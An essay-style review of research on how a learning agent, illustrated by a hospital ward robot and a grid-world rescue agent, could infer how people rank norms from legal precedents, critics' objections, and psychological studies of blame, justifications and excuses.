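One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only one month there, and the court ruled against him because of the short stay. Mrs B had also spent one month there and had a job and a bank account, and the court ruled for her because of the job. These decisions conflict over whether a job outweighs a short stay. Mr C has a job and has spent one month there, but he still owns a house at home. Mr A's case is a defeater of any ruling for Mr C, and Mrs B's case is not a supporter of one, because she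 won without a house counting against her. Mr C must therefore lose, despite the conflict between the precedents.

When both outcomes remain permitted and each contradicts some past case, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. For a robot that has recorded some errors as decisions, this works roughly like a vote. A single misread label will lose to several sound decisions made in similar circumstances, but a mistake that somebody makes and defends every week will win. A mistake that no later case contradicts will never be tested this way. The procedure has no step for determining which of the conflicting cases was the error.

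Lawyers can also stop treating a bad decision as binding. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds dates and a hierarchy of courts to a model of precedent, so that it can represent cases that a later court has overruled and cases decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of an authority that should have settled them. Neither kind binds later courts. On the ward, an excuse could similarly be a reason to set a case aside. If Tuesday's nurse admits that he misread the label, the robot can delete his case, which removes the conflict with Monday's ranking.

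The reason model cannot represent excuses. Each case consists of facts, a reason and an outcome, on the assumption that somebody chose the outcome for that reason. An error followed by an honest excuse should therefore not be included as a case, and somebody has to exclude it by hand because the model has no way to identify it.

Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, represent each case in more detail, as a chain of rules about what the parties must or may do. They also drop the assumption that every feature of a case is known to favour one side. A robot in its first week would need a model without that assumption, because it could not yet know whether an open door is a reason to stay quiet, a reason to deliver, or neither.

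### An agent that learns from criticism

A court explains its own decision, but a robot in training will more often hear reasons from people who object to its actions, and these reveal the critic's priorities, not the robot's. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that learns from such objections in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, using Horty's logic of default rules. A default rule has the form "if this fact holds, do that", and a higher-ranked rule can override it.

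A small grid world illustrates the design. A narrow bridge connects two shores, and the agent has to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern one as fast as it can. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the water. In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the agent's way to the first.

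Suppose the agent has the rules "if a person is on the bridge, wait" and "if a person is drowning, rescue them", but has not learnt which one takes priority. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It reads off the morally relevant facts. Somebody is on the bridge and somebody is drowning, so both rules apply.
2. It checks whether any single move would serve both duties. The rescue requires a step down onto the bridge, which the duty to wait rules out, so it notes that the duties conflict.
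3. It looks for sets of rules that an ideal reasoner could act on. Each rule in such a set must apply, must not clash with the other rules in the set, and must not clash with a higher-ranked rule that applies. Without a ranking, "wait" alone qualifies and so does "rescue" alone.
4. It picks one of these sets at random. Say it picks "wait".
5. It blocks every move that is incompatible with waiting. This removes "down" and leaves left, right, up, idling, and pulling somebody out of an adjacent square. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which has learnt from rewards how to deliver packages, chooses among the remaining moves.
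6. A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, objects if the move was wrong. The objection pairs what the agent should have done with the reason: it should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning.
7. The agent adds the rule "if a person is drowning, rescue them" if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks it above every rule in the set it acted on.

"Rescue" now outranks "wait". The next time the agent meets the hard case, only "rescue" qualifies at step 3, and it crosses the bridge.

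The reason matters here much as it does in a court's decision. If the judge had said only "you should have gone down", the agent would not know whether the reason was the drowning person, the package or something else on the southern shore. Knowing the reason lets the agent apply one objection to every later state in which the same facts hold.

However, the agent generalises further than a court would, because it ranks whole rules regardless of the other circumstances. After its one lesson, it would push three people off the bridge to reach one swimmer, unless somebody gave it a separate label for a crowded bridge. A court bound by the same precedent could distinguish the crowded bridge from the earlier case.

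Step 7 also ranks the new reason above every rule the agent was following, including rules unrelated to the objection. For example, suppose a ward robot is keeping quiet and keeping the drug cabinet locked when somebody tells it that it should have brought the urgent medicine at once. The robot will rank urgent medicine above quiet, as intended, but also above locking the cabinet, which the speaker never compared with it. If locking the cabinet would delay the medicine one night, the robot would leave it open.

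### The agent in operation

Baum and colleagues published the design without experiments. Dargasz built a version for her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). She separates duties that forbid something, such as pushing people off the bridge, from duties that set a goal, such as a rescue. The agent continues its delivery under a prohibition but can't make the forbidden moves. When a duty sets a goal, the agent pursues only that goal until it has achieved it.

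The agent's skills came from three neural networks. One learned to deliver packages and another learned to rescue people, in 3,000 practice episodes each. The third learned to predict which move would push somebody in. The judge was a program with two built-in rules, to rescue people and not to push them in, and it ranked rescuing higher. After 100 episodes of the judge's feedback, the agent had learned the same two rules in the same order.

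Dargasz then ran the agent for 1,000 test episodes. For comparison, she trained a second agent on a single reward that added points for deliveries and rescues and deducted points for pushing people. She used an existing method to compute the weights.

| Over 1,000 episodes | Agent with ranked reasons | Agent with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
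| Of these, episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Times it pushed somebody off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with ranked reasons detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and pushed somebody off the bridge 44 times. Dargasz takes the matching counts as evidence that the agent broke the lower-ranked rule only when it had to choose, as the judge had taught it.

The agent with ranked reasons didn't have to choose between the two rules. Swimmers in this version of the world stay afloat long enough for a rescuer to wait one step, let the person on the bridge move on, and still arrive in time. The agent with weighted rewards learnt to wait and kept both rules. The agent with ranked reasons could not learn this, because its design counts only one move as compatible with a rescue, the next move its rescue network would make. Any pause counts as abandoning the swimmer, so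 the agent treated short delays as norm conflicts. It had learnt the right priority from the judge but applied it where no priority was needed.

Dargasz defends the judge's ranking by pointing out that the judge doesn't know how long swimmers last or how likely a collision is to push somebody in. She also tested a version in which swimmers drowned with probability 0.1 at each step and a collision pushed the other person in half the time. In 1,000 episodes that all started in the hard case, the agent rescued the swimmer 761 times and pushed somebody off the bridge 456 times. The weighted agent's advantage in the first test also came partly from the world being predictable. It had learnt where people fall in and waited there, so it met more swimmers.

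The experiment used no human feedback. It shows only that an agent can recover one ranking of two rules from the stated reasons of a judge that is always consistent, always gives its true reason, and sees exactly the same facts as the agent.

### When the agent misses the swimmer

The update in step 7 treats every objection as evidence that the agent ranked its reasons wrongly. But an agent can fail to rescue a swimmer for other causes, one of which appeared in Dargasz's own tests. Her judge required the agent to save whoever had fallen in first, while the rescue network had learned to save whoever was nearest. The judge therefore objected to an agent that had correctly concluded it must rescue people but was rescuing them in a different order. The published update, applied literally, would have ranked the rescue rule above itself. Dargasz's program avoids this by ignoring an objection when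 the agent had already identified the right duty. This protects the ranking but discards the information that the agent was carrying out the duty badly.

Neither version can represent a different failure, in which the agent overlooks the swimmer. In the simulated world, the agent receives a complete list of relevant facts, and the judge may cite only facts on that list. A robot with a camera has no such list, and in glare off the water it might see the person on the bridge but miss the swimmer below.

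Suppose first that, in the hard case, the robot waits and a bystander tells it that it should have rescued the swimmer. The update ranks rescuing above waiting. This is a fair reading of what the bystander thinks, because he saw both people and still wanted the rescue. But the robot waited because it had seen nobody in the water, so even with the correct ranking it will wait again the next time low sun keeps it from seeing a swimmer.

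Now suppose that the swimmer is within arm's reach while the robot waits at the bridge. The robot can pull her out and still wait, so the two norms do not conflict. But it fails to notice her and does nothing. The bystander rightly says that it should have pulled her out because she was drowning. Because the robot was acting on "wait", it now ranks "rescue" above "wait". But the bystander has not said which norm matters more. He may believe that nobody should ever push one person into the water to reach another, and the robot has inferred the opposite from his remark.

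The same thing happens if the robot's camera works but nobody has taught it the rescue rule. It correctly learns that the rule exists, and in the same step ranks the rule above whatever it was doing.

The robot could often use its own records to tell these cases apart, because the objection is about a specific fact. It can look up whether it had registered that fact, whether it had a rule about it, and which rules it was acting on.

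| What the robot finds in its records | What went wrong | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| It had not registered the swimmer | Perception | Its detection of swimmers |
| It had registered her but had no rule about drowning | Ignorance of the norm | Add the rule |
| It was already acting on the rescue rule | Execution | Its rescue skills |
| It knew both rules, they conflicted, and it chose to wait | Ranking | Rank rescuing above waiting |

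In the top two rows, the robot should also change the ranking if the duties really conflicted, which it can check by rerunning step 2 with the missing fact or rule added. The robot can tell an error from a deliberate trade-off more easily in its own case than in the nurse's, because it can read its own log and no one has such a record of her reasoning. Baum and colleagues' update uses the fact named by the judge only to build the rule, and skips the comparison.

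### What contradictory feedback does to the ordering

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to later work. As published, their update only adds rankings and keeps no record of the objections behind them.

Some days later, the robot that wrongly learned to rank rescuing above waiting meets the hard case. It sees both people, crosses the bridge and knocks the man on it into the water. The same bystander objects that it should have waited, because somebody was on the bridge. The robot now adds "wait above rescue" to the "rescue above wait" it already had. Its ordering is contradictory because it misread the bystander's first remark, although his view was consistent throughout.

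The next time the hard case comes up, both rules apply, and each conflicts with a rule that outranks it. On the usual reading of Horty's definitions, step 3 eliminates both rules, and the only acceptable set is the empty one. With no duty to follow, the robot blocks no moves and goes back to delivering its package by the shortest route, across the occupied bridge. A robot that had never learned a ranking would at least have picked one of the two duties at random.

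Further objections don't help, because the robot already has both rules and was acting on neither, so there is nothing to rank the cited reason above. Ten earlier objections that all agreed would not have prevented the problem, because the update doesn't count objections, and one contrary remark cancels them all. In Dargasz's version the error can spread, because her program also adds every ranking that follows from the existing ones. If A outranks B and B outranks C, a single mistaken remark that puts C above A leaves each of the three outranking both of the others.

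Canavotto's approach handles the same remarks better. Suppose three people have seen the hard case. Two wanted the robot to carry out the rescue because somebody was drowning, and one wanted it to wait because somebody was on the bridge. Recorded as cases, these verdicts conflict, but each decision has a supporter, so both remain permitted. Rescuing has two supporters and one defeater, while waiting has one supporter and two defeaters, so the robot should rescue. It would still have one of the two duties to act on, and further remarks could change the balance.

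Storing the cases also lets the robot correct for a critic's mistakes. If the person who wanted the robot to wait later says that he hadn't seen the swimmer, the robot can delete his verdict and everything that followed from it. An agent that kept only the ordering can't tell which rankings came from him.

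## Experiments on how blame responds to justifications and excuses

The critics in these logical models either object to an act or accept it. Most people criticise by degrees, and they often criticise less, or more, once they hear why somebody did something. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the steps by which a person reaches such a judgment. In their account, the path model of blame, an observer works through a series of questions:

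1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they bring it about intentionally?
4. If they did, do their reasons justify it?
5. If they did not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

An observer who answers no to the second question may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. The path forks after the third question. If the agent acted intentionally, the observer assigns little blame when the reasons were good and a lot when they were bad. If the agent did not intend the outcome, the observer assigns blame only if the agent had a duty to prevent it and was able to, which requires both foreseeing it and having the means to stop it.

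Observers can skip steps whose answers they already know. For example, anyone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he did not mean to and that he was supposed to remember.

### The fork on the ward

The fork is similar to the distinction between a deliberate trade-off and an error. Suppose the ward manager learns that the nurse's trolley woke a patient at 2 a.m. His next question depends on whether he thinks the nurse knew which trolley she had.

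| What the manager believes | What he then asks | A fact that lowers his blame | A fact that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew the trolley was noisy | Why did she take it? | Bed nine was deteriorating | She wanted to finish her round early |
| She took it by mistake | Should she have noticed, and could she have? | The trolleys look alike in the dark | The noisy one has a bright label on its handle |

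The robot could use the manager's reactions to new information to work out whether he thinks the nurse chose to make the noise or made it by mistake. If he thinks it was a mistake, information about bed nine will matter little to him, and if he thinks it was a choice, information about the labels will matter little. Suppose he is fairly annoyed with her. If he becomes more annoyed on hearing that the medicine could have waited until morning, he was treating the noise as her choice. If that makes no difference but he becomes less annoyed on hearing that the trolleys look alike in the dark, he was treating it as a mistake. Malle and colleagues do not propose this test, but it follows from their model.

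The test works only if the new fact does not show whether she took the medicine on purpose. "She took it because bed nine needed the medicine straight away" gives a reason, and people have reasons only for what they choose to do. A manager who had assumed a mistake would realize on hearing it that she acted on purpose, and might then lower his blame. The robot could not tell from the drop alone whether he had first thought the act was deliberate or a mistake.

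The fork also does not match the split exactly. The nurse who takes the noisy trolley because it is nearer is on the intentional branch, where only the question about reasons distinguishes her from a nurse who makes a trade-off. The nurse on loan who has never heard of the quiet rule is also on that branch if she knows the trolley is loud, even though her violation is an error. An observer who asks only whether she meant to take that trolley will expect her to justify her choice, although she did not know it needed justifying.

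Malle and colleagues also take for granted how observers rank norms, which is what the robot most needs to learn. They treat the judgment that one norm overrides another as a separate kind of moral judgment and mostly set it aside. They assume that observers already have norms, about which they sometimes disagree, so which reasons count as good depends on the community's norms, the observer's ideology and the agent's role. The fourth question is therefore the important one for a learner, because the observer's answer depends on how he ranks the norms.

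### Do people ask in this order?

Guglielmo and Malle tested the order in which people ask questions when assigning blame, in experiments that Malle and colleagues summarise. Participants read about a bad event and could find out more before deciding who or what was to blame. In one version they could ask anything, and the researchers sorted the questions by type. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about the cause. If they knew that a person had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and if they knew that too, they asked about reasons.

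The pattern was less consistent for unintentional events. People often asked whether the agent could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and other people who might have been involved. In a second version, the researchers offered particular kinds of information. Participants were quickest and most likely to accept the kinds the model predicts, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

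Monroe and Malle tested whether people judge blame along separate branches for intentional and accidental acts. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and rated how much blame Eric deserved. Some then learnt his reason for doing it, which implied that the act was intentional. Others learnt whether he could have prevented it, which is consistent with an accident. Participants who had to switch from the accidental branch to the intentional one took longer to revise their ratings. The delay appeared among both students and people from the wider community. It persisted when the researchers made switches far more common than the alternative, so surprise alone does not explain it.

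There is less evidence about how the agent's duty to prevent an accident affects blame, because most experiments use stories in which the duty is obvious. An older finding is that people hold those higher in a hierarchy to stricter duties and blame them more when things go wrong. People may therefore blame a senior nurse on the ward more than a trainee for the same slip, although quiet matters equally in both cases.

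### Changing one's mind about blame

If observers work through these questions in good faith, mitigating facts should reduce blame about as readily as damning facts increase it. If they want to blame somebody and look for reasons afterwards, they should readily accept damning facts and resist mitigating ones. Monroe and Malle compared these predictions in four studies.

Participants first read about a violation, described with a verb that suggested whether the agent had meant it, and rated the agent's blame. They then learnt something new and rated the agent again. The new information was of one of these kinds:

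- The act was intentional, or it was not.
- The agent had a good reason for it, or a bad one.
- The agent could have prevented it, or could not.

Participants were as ready to lower their blame after mitigating information as to raise it after aggravating information. This was true separately for intention, reasons and preventability. A control group received all the information at once and gave a single rating. Its average rating matched the final average of the participants who rated twice, so the averages showed no lasting effect of first impressions.

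This means a learner can use the rating of somebody who has heard the explanation without correcting for what that person thought before hearing it. But good reasons and good excuses both lower blame, so the learner still has to know which one the observer heard. Participants in these studies also read the new information as part of the story and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a ward manager may doubt a nurse's explanation because the nurse would rather avoid blame.

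### The case that blame comes first

Mark Alicke has argued for the opposite view for decades. In his culpable control model, observers consider evidence about control: whether the agent meant to behave as she did, whether her behaviour produced the outcome, and whether she foresaw it or should have. But they first react to everything else, including how bad the outcome was and what sort of person caused it. A negative reaction makes them want to blame the agent, and they then interpret the evidence about control to fit.

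If Alicke is right, a manager who is already angry with a nurse he dislikes may conclude for that reason that she knew which trolley she had. His opinion about her intention would then come from his blame and could not serve as independent evidence. If she had only made a slip, a robot that trusted his opinion would record it as a trade-off.

Several experiments support this view. Alicke (1992) described a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. Participants held the driver more responsible for causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. In another story, a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, collecting some clothes for her. Alicke and Zell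 (2009) found that people blamed a dislikable man more than a likable one for accidentally punching a woman, although they had learnt about his character from unrelated events.

Joshua Knobe's work on side effects bears on the point where the path forks, the judgment of whether an act was intentional. In his best-known story, a company chairman approves a programme to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and not caring either way. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that people judged harmful side effects on the environment to be intentional and helpful ones not. The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both versions. If the badness of an effect changes whether people call it intentional, they cannot be deciding whether it was intentional before they evaluate what happened.

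### Replies

Malle and colleagues argue that participants in Alicke's experiments were using relevant evidence. Somebody hiding cocaine may well drive faster and less attentively than somebody hiding a present, and the study did not measure whether participants assumed this. The homeowner who shot the boyfriend was wrong about who was in the house, which suggests that he should have checked. Young and colleagues (2010) separated false beliefs from bad outcomes. People blamed agents with false beliefs more even when the outcome was neutral, and in cases comparable to the shooting, a bad outcome added no detectable blame when the belief was false.

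Some versions of the experiments included a control group that learnt nothing about the victim's identity. Compared with this group, blame was typically no higher for the worse outcome, but it was lower for the less bad one. A desire to blame should instead have raised blame for the worse outcome without lowering it for the less bad one.

Nadler and McDonnell found a similar pattern using a story in which a man stores oxygen tanks in his garden shed, the shed explodes, and a teenager dies. Participants blamed the man more if he was a coach illegally giving the oxygen to his players than if he kept it for his medical supply business, and they blamed him least if he was a father who needed it for his sick daughter. In a later study, Nadler found that an agent's character affected blame when each participant judged one agent, but not when they judged both a good and a bad one. A robot might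 therefore learn more by asking the manager about two nurses who made the same noise than by asking about one.

Together with the symmetrical updating, these replies make a general desire to blame look unlikely. But the robot still faces much the same difficulty, because if the manager treats the nurse's reputation as evidence of whether she was careless, his blame partly measures her reputation, even if the inference is sensible. Malle and colleagues also point out that because the stories are invented, there is no fact against which to check what participants infer. This makes it hard to prove an inference either biased or sound.

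According to Malle and colleagues, people's concept of an intentional act includes a desire for the outcome, an intention to bring it about, belief, skill and awareness. The chairman in Knobe's experiment expects the harm but neither wants it nor aims at it, so people who call it intentional are applying a looser standard.

The looser standard may be reasonable. A chairman who goes ahead with a plan despite a known harm shows that he put profit ahead of avoiding it. If the plan instead has a benefit he doesn't care about, going ahead doesn't show how he weighs that benefit against anything else. People may call the harm intentional because he knowingly accepted it for the sake of profit, and that kind of acceptance is also part of what makes a violation a trade-off.

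The nurse's noise is the same kind of side effect, since she doesn't deliver medicine in order to wake people. Whether a colleague says she woke the patient intentionally may therefore depend on how much the colleague minds the noise. For a robot, whether she knew it would be loud is probably a safer question than whether she did it on purpose.

### A second motive

Monroe and Malle varied intention, reasons and preventability. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias" in updating and attributions*, focused on reasons, and some of their stories are clear conflicts between norms. In one, the captain of a fishing boat decides not to buy expensive new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Buying them would have forced him to lay off crew members who would struggle to find other work. Participants could also learn that he sells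 dolphin fins on the black market.

Some participants learnt about the jobs first and others about the fins. They rated the captain or his actions from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (completely moral), learnt the other motive, and rated again. Both groups ended with the same information and differed only in the order they received it. In the first study, which used 24 such stories, the average rating when the selfish motive came first rose from 2.71 to 3.95 after participants learnt the moral motive. When the moral motive came first, the average fell from 4.01 to 3.34.

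| Study | Participants | Rise after learning a moral motive | Fall after learning a selfish motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 549 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| 3, second motive for the same act | 257 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 3, second story about an unrelated act | 256 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

In all three studies, learning of a moral motive for an act changed ratings more than learning of a selfish one. When the new information was about an unrelated act, a bad act had a slightly larger effect than a good one, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Good information therefore had the larger effect only when it explained the act being judged. This favours the view that people take justifications seriously, since observers who wanted to condemn the captain would have kept their low first rating.

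The results also differ from Monroe and Malle's. Updating was not symmetrical, and people with identical information gave different final ratings, averaging 3.95 or 3.34 depending on which motive they had learnt last. The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues asked about morality rather than blame, and their second motive added to the first without cancelling it. Still, a robot that collects ratings should record what each observer knew and in what order they learnt it.

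When a captain justified his choice by citing his crew's jobs, the average rating rose only to about 4, the middle of the scale. On the whole, participants stopped condemning the choice but did not endorse it. Kim and colleagues link such middling ratings to the difficulty of deciding between two arguably moral options. The rise of 1.24 points is therefore not enough for a learner to conclude that participants think jobs matter more than dolphins. Ratings of the selfish agents also rose, by 0.24 points, when the second piece of information was morally irrelevant.

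In the second study, participants reported whether they had learnt more about the person or about the situation. They learnt relatively more about the situation from moral motives than from selfish ones, as one would expect if a justification depends on its circumstances. But this difference statistically accounted for only about 5% of the effect of the new motive on the ratings.

### When intentions count for little

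A good reason or excuse can lower blame only if observers care what the agent knew and wanted. Kupfer and colleagues review when observers care less about this. They propose that people consider an agent's mental states when the benefits, such as learning whether she will be a reliable partner, exceed the effort and social risks, and otherwise judge by what happened. The account fits findings from many fields, but one could explain nearly any result after the fact by positing some benefit or drawback.

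Distraction is one such condition. Participants with a second task could still tell accidents from intentional harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly than participants without one. A manager distracted by three ringing call bells may know that a nurse took the wrong trolley by accident and still snap at her. People between about 60 and 90 also condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, and they more readily infer that somebody was careless. Much of the blame a hospital robot hears will come from patients of that age.

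An observer's relationship to the agent can weaken both justifications and excuses. In a 2019 study, Monroe and Malle told strong political partisans in the United States that a violation was accidental, or that the agent had a good reason for it, such as self-defence. Either explanation reduced their blame less when the agent belonged to the other side. People therefore don't always update their blame as even-handedly as they did in the earlier studies. They also judge the same wrong more leniently when a friend or relative commits it, so low blame from the nurse's best friend may reflect the friendship more than the ward's priorities.

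Some norms are designed to apply regardless of intention. English courts have held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, and contract law generally makes people liable for a breach whether they meant it or not. Lawmakers tend to adopt such rules when an activity is dangerous or when it would be hard to prove what somebody was thinking. A ward might likewise reprimand anyone who leaves its drug cabinet unlocked, whatever the reason. The robot could learn from a reprimand for forgetting that locking the cabinet matters a great deal, but not whether it matters more than bringing urgent medicine.

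Barrett and colleagues (2016) found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to intentions than people in eight small-scale societies did. But the weight varied with the scenario in every society, and Kupfer and colleagues caution against dividing cultures into those that consider mental states and those that don't.

### Reading a blame rating

Suppose the manager rates the nurse's blame at 20 out of 100. He may think that the urgent medicine justified the noise, or that nobody could have told the trolleys apart in the dark, or he may not mind noise at all. The robot first has to find out whether he thinks she chose to make the noise.

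If he thinks she did, the low rating suggests that he accepts her putting medicine before quiet in those circumstances. But as with the captain's nets, he may only find her choice defensible and might have accepted the opposite choice too. It would help to ask how he would rate her for making the same noise to deliver vitamins. If he would give her 70, the urgency of the medicine accounts for the 50-point difference, and he is probably comparing the two norms. If he would still give her 20, he may simply be lenient, or fond of her, and the rating is poor evidence about medicine.

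If the manager thinks the noise was an accident, low blame is weak evidence of his priorities. He could decide that the nurse had no way of knowing whether he ranked quiet above everything else or last. High blame for an accident is slightly more informative, because he would be unlikely to expect her to take care over something that didn't matter, but he still has not weighed quiet against another norm. Bad luck can also raise the blame rating. If the patient who woke up then fell on her way to the bathroom, he may infer that the nurse was more careless and blame her more for the same slip.

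The robot could instead ask whether the act was wrong, since Kupfer and colleagues report that such judgments depend less on the outcome than blame does. But Malle and colleagues suggest that someone may think lying is always wrong and yet not blame a person who lied to protect another's feelings. If people judge noise at night the same way, their answers about wrongness would show that the nurse broke a norm, but only their blame would show whether they accepted her reason. Malle and colleagues leave it to future research whether people consider an agent's detailed reasons when they call an act wrong.

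High blame for an intentional violation has several possible causes. The manager may rank quiet above medicine, or he may not believe that the medicine was urgent. He can usually say which. Malle and colleagues observe that people can call an act wrong without being able to say why, but that it is socially unacceptable to say somebody deserves blame without offering a reason. The robot can therefore ask the manager to explain his blame, just as it asks the nurse to explain her noise. If he answers that the quiet trolley was right beside her, he sees no conflict between the norms, and his blame is not evidence that he ranks one above the other.

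## Experiments on what listeners infer from blame and explanations

A robot won't always be able to question the manager. It may only overhear that he blames one nurse more than another, and have to work out what each nurse did. People make such inferences easily. If a football fan blames the goalkeeper for a defeat, a listener who missed the match assumes the goalkeeper let in an easy shot. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in *Inference from social evaluation* by reversing the usual experiment on blame. They told participants who had received blame or praise and asked them to infer what had happened.

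They model the listener with Bayes' rule. The speaker assigns blame based on the facts, and the listener infers those facts by considering how likely the speaker would be to assign blame that way in each possible situation. In their example, Andrew's group fails an assignment and he blames George more than Amanda. Suppose that one of the two didn't try, and that it's equally likely to have been either. Suppose also that Andrew singles out George with probability 0.8 if George didn't try and 0.3 if Amanda didn't. The listener should then believe that George didn't try with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73.

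### Who knew, and who meant it

In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online read 15 short stories, three for each of five factors that earlier research had shown to affect blame. In each story, someone blamed one person more or less than another, and participants chose which of the two fit a description.

| Factor | Example story | Expected inference about the person who gets more blame |
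|---|---|---|
| Ability | Neither friend helps to fix a flat tyre | Is better at fixing tyres |
| Effort | A group project gets a failing grade | Didn't try very hard |
| Knowledge | Neither friend answers a text asking for a lift from the airport, and only one saw it | Saw the text |
| Intention | Two footballers both step on a player who has fallen over | Did it on purpose |
| Social role | Neither friend comes to a birthday party | Is the closer friend |

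Participants chose the expected person in an average of 13.16 of the 15 stories, compared with the 7.5 expected from guessing. For each story, a majority chose that person.

The stories about knowledge and intention matter most for a norm learner, because they concern whether an act was a choice or an error. Participants heard only who got more blame, with no justification or excuse, and most could still infer who had acted knowingly or on purpose. If the ward manager blames one nurse more than another for the same noise, a robot could similarly suspect that the nurse who got more blame knew which trolley she had.

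The robot's task is harder, though, because the question at the end of each story told participants which factor to think about. The manager might blame the first nurse more because she knew about the noise, because she is senior, or because she made no effort to find the quiet trolley. Even if the robot correctly infers that she knew, it has not learnt why she went ahead. Similarly, the friend who saw the text and ignored it may have been at a funeral or watching television.

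### Praise for fetching coffee

The stories show which person listeners choose, but not how confident they should be. To get numerical predictions, Davis and colleagues used maps on which someone walks from home to the office, stopping at a coffee shop to get a coffee for a coworker. Crossing a quiet square takes one unit of effort, and a busy square takes three.

Their model assumes that people do something only if they value the result at more than its cost. On one map, the route through the coffee shop costs 23 units and the direct route to the office costs 13. Getting the coffee therefore adds 10 units, so the walker must value her colleague's having it at more than 10. In the model, praise is proportional to this lower limit.

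A nurse's justification similarly limits how much weight she can be giving to quiet. But the coffee model compares a colleague's benefit with the walker's own effort, rather than two norms.

Fifty participants rated how much praise the walker deserved on each of 48 maps. Davis and colleagues compared the model with one that used the total effort of the walk and one that used both kinds of effort.

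| Model of praise | Correlation with average ratings | Participants it described best |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.68 | 5 |
| Extra effort | 0.92 | 31 |
| Both | 0.93 | 13 |

A constant best described the ratings of the one remaining participant. Most people evidently compared the walk with what the walker would have done otherwise, and gave little credit for a coffee shop that was on the way.

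Another 50 participants saw two possible routes, learnt whether the walker had received low, medium or high praise, and marked on a slider which route she had probably taken. To predict their answers, Davis and colleagues placed the three labels at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of predicted praise and allowed for some scatter around each. They then used Bayes' rule to compare how well the label fitted each route. They predicted the answers most accurately when they used the first group's praise ratings instead of a model's. The model with both kinds of effort also predicted them well.

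But the model using total effort now did slightly better than the one using extra effort, although it had fitted the ratings much less well. For example, when told that someone had received high praise, participants favoured a long route with the coffee shop on the way over a shorter one with a real detour. Davis and colleagues suggest that some participants found it too much work to imagine the direct route on both maps and compared the routes' lengths instead. Listeners can therefore share a speaker's standards for praise and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because they apply those standards less carefully when inferring what the praised person did.

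### Blame when a group fails

In the third experiment, three fishermen live by separate lakes and share their earnings equally. Fallen trees block the road to the village, and nobody can sell fish until the road is clear. Each fisherman's strength, from one to three, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can remove in a day. They know each other's strengths and the number of trees, but they can't communicate, so each has to decide alone whether to fish or clear the road.

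When the group earns less than it could have, the model calculates each fisherman's blame from two components:

blame = β₁ × (1 − p) + β₂ × 1 / (N + 1)

Here p is the probability that a sensible fisherman in his position would have done what he did. If he obviously should have cleared the road but went fishing, p is close to zero and this component is close to one. Davis and colleagues calculate p by assuming that each fisherman thinks about what the others will do.

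The second component measures his causal role. N is the smallest number of other fishermen who would have had to act differently for a change in his own action to produce the best result. The component is 1 if he could have produced that result alone (N = 0) and 1/2 if one other fisherman also had to change (N = 1). The weights β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the model to people's ratings.

Davis and colleagues first tested the model's account of what a fisherman should do. Fifty participants judged situations drawn from a set of 54, and the model's predictions matched most of the average answers. But a simpler rule, which lists the best possible outcomes and chooses at random among the actions they require, described 24 of the 50 individuals better.

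Another 59 participants rated how much each fisherman was to blame in a selection of failures. Predictions based on what the fisherman should have done correlated with the average ratings at 0.77, predictions based on his causal role at 0.73, and predictions based on both at 0.83. The model combining both also best described the ratings of 36 individual participants.

The last group inferred missing facts from the blame each fisherman received. One picture showed a fisherman of strength three and two of strength one, who had all gone fishing. When the two weak men received high blame and the strong man low blame, participants mostly inferred that one tree was blocking the road, since either weak man could have removed it. When the blame was reversed, they inferred three trees, which the strong man could have removed alone. Across 36 such pictures, the combined model again predicted the answers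 better than either component, although it was clearly wrong about some. These results come from 50 people who passed two attention checks. Another 40 failed, at a time when automated programs were a known problem on the recruitment site.

In some pictures, the two components supported different answers. In one, all three men went to clear the road, and the two men of strength two received high blame while the man of strength one received low blame. If three trees blocked the road, either stronger man could have produced the best result by fishing instead. If one tree blocked the road, the weakest man should have cleared it while the other two fished. Participants chose one tree, so they explained the blame by what the men should have done rather than by whose choice would have changed the result.

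A norm learner needs exactly this part of blame, but participants in the fishing village study already know it, because they know that all three men want the largest catch.

### Punishment and the punisher

When a speaker punishes somebody, listeners may not be able to take his standards for granted, because he may have motives besides justice. As Davis and colleagues summarise it, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) model a punisher who considers the harm to the target, the benefit to society (such as deterring others), the burden on himself, and what observers will think of him. Radkani and Saxe (2023) used this framework in *What people learn from punishment* to show that observers infer both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher.

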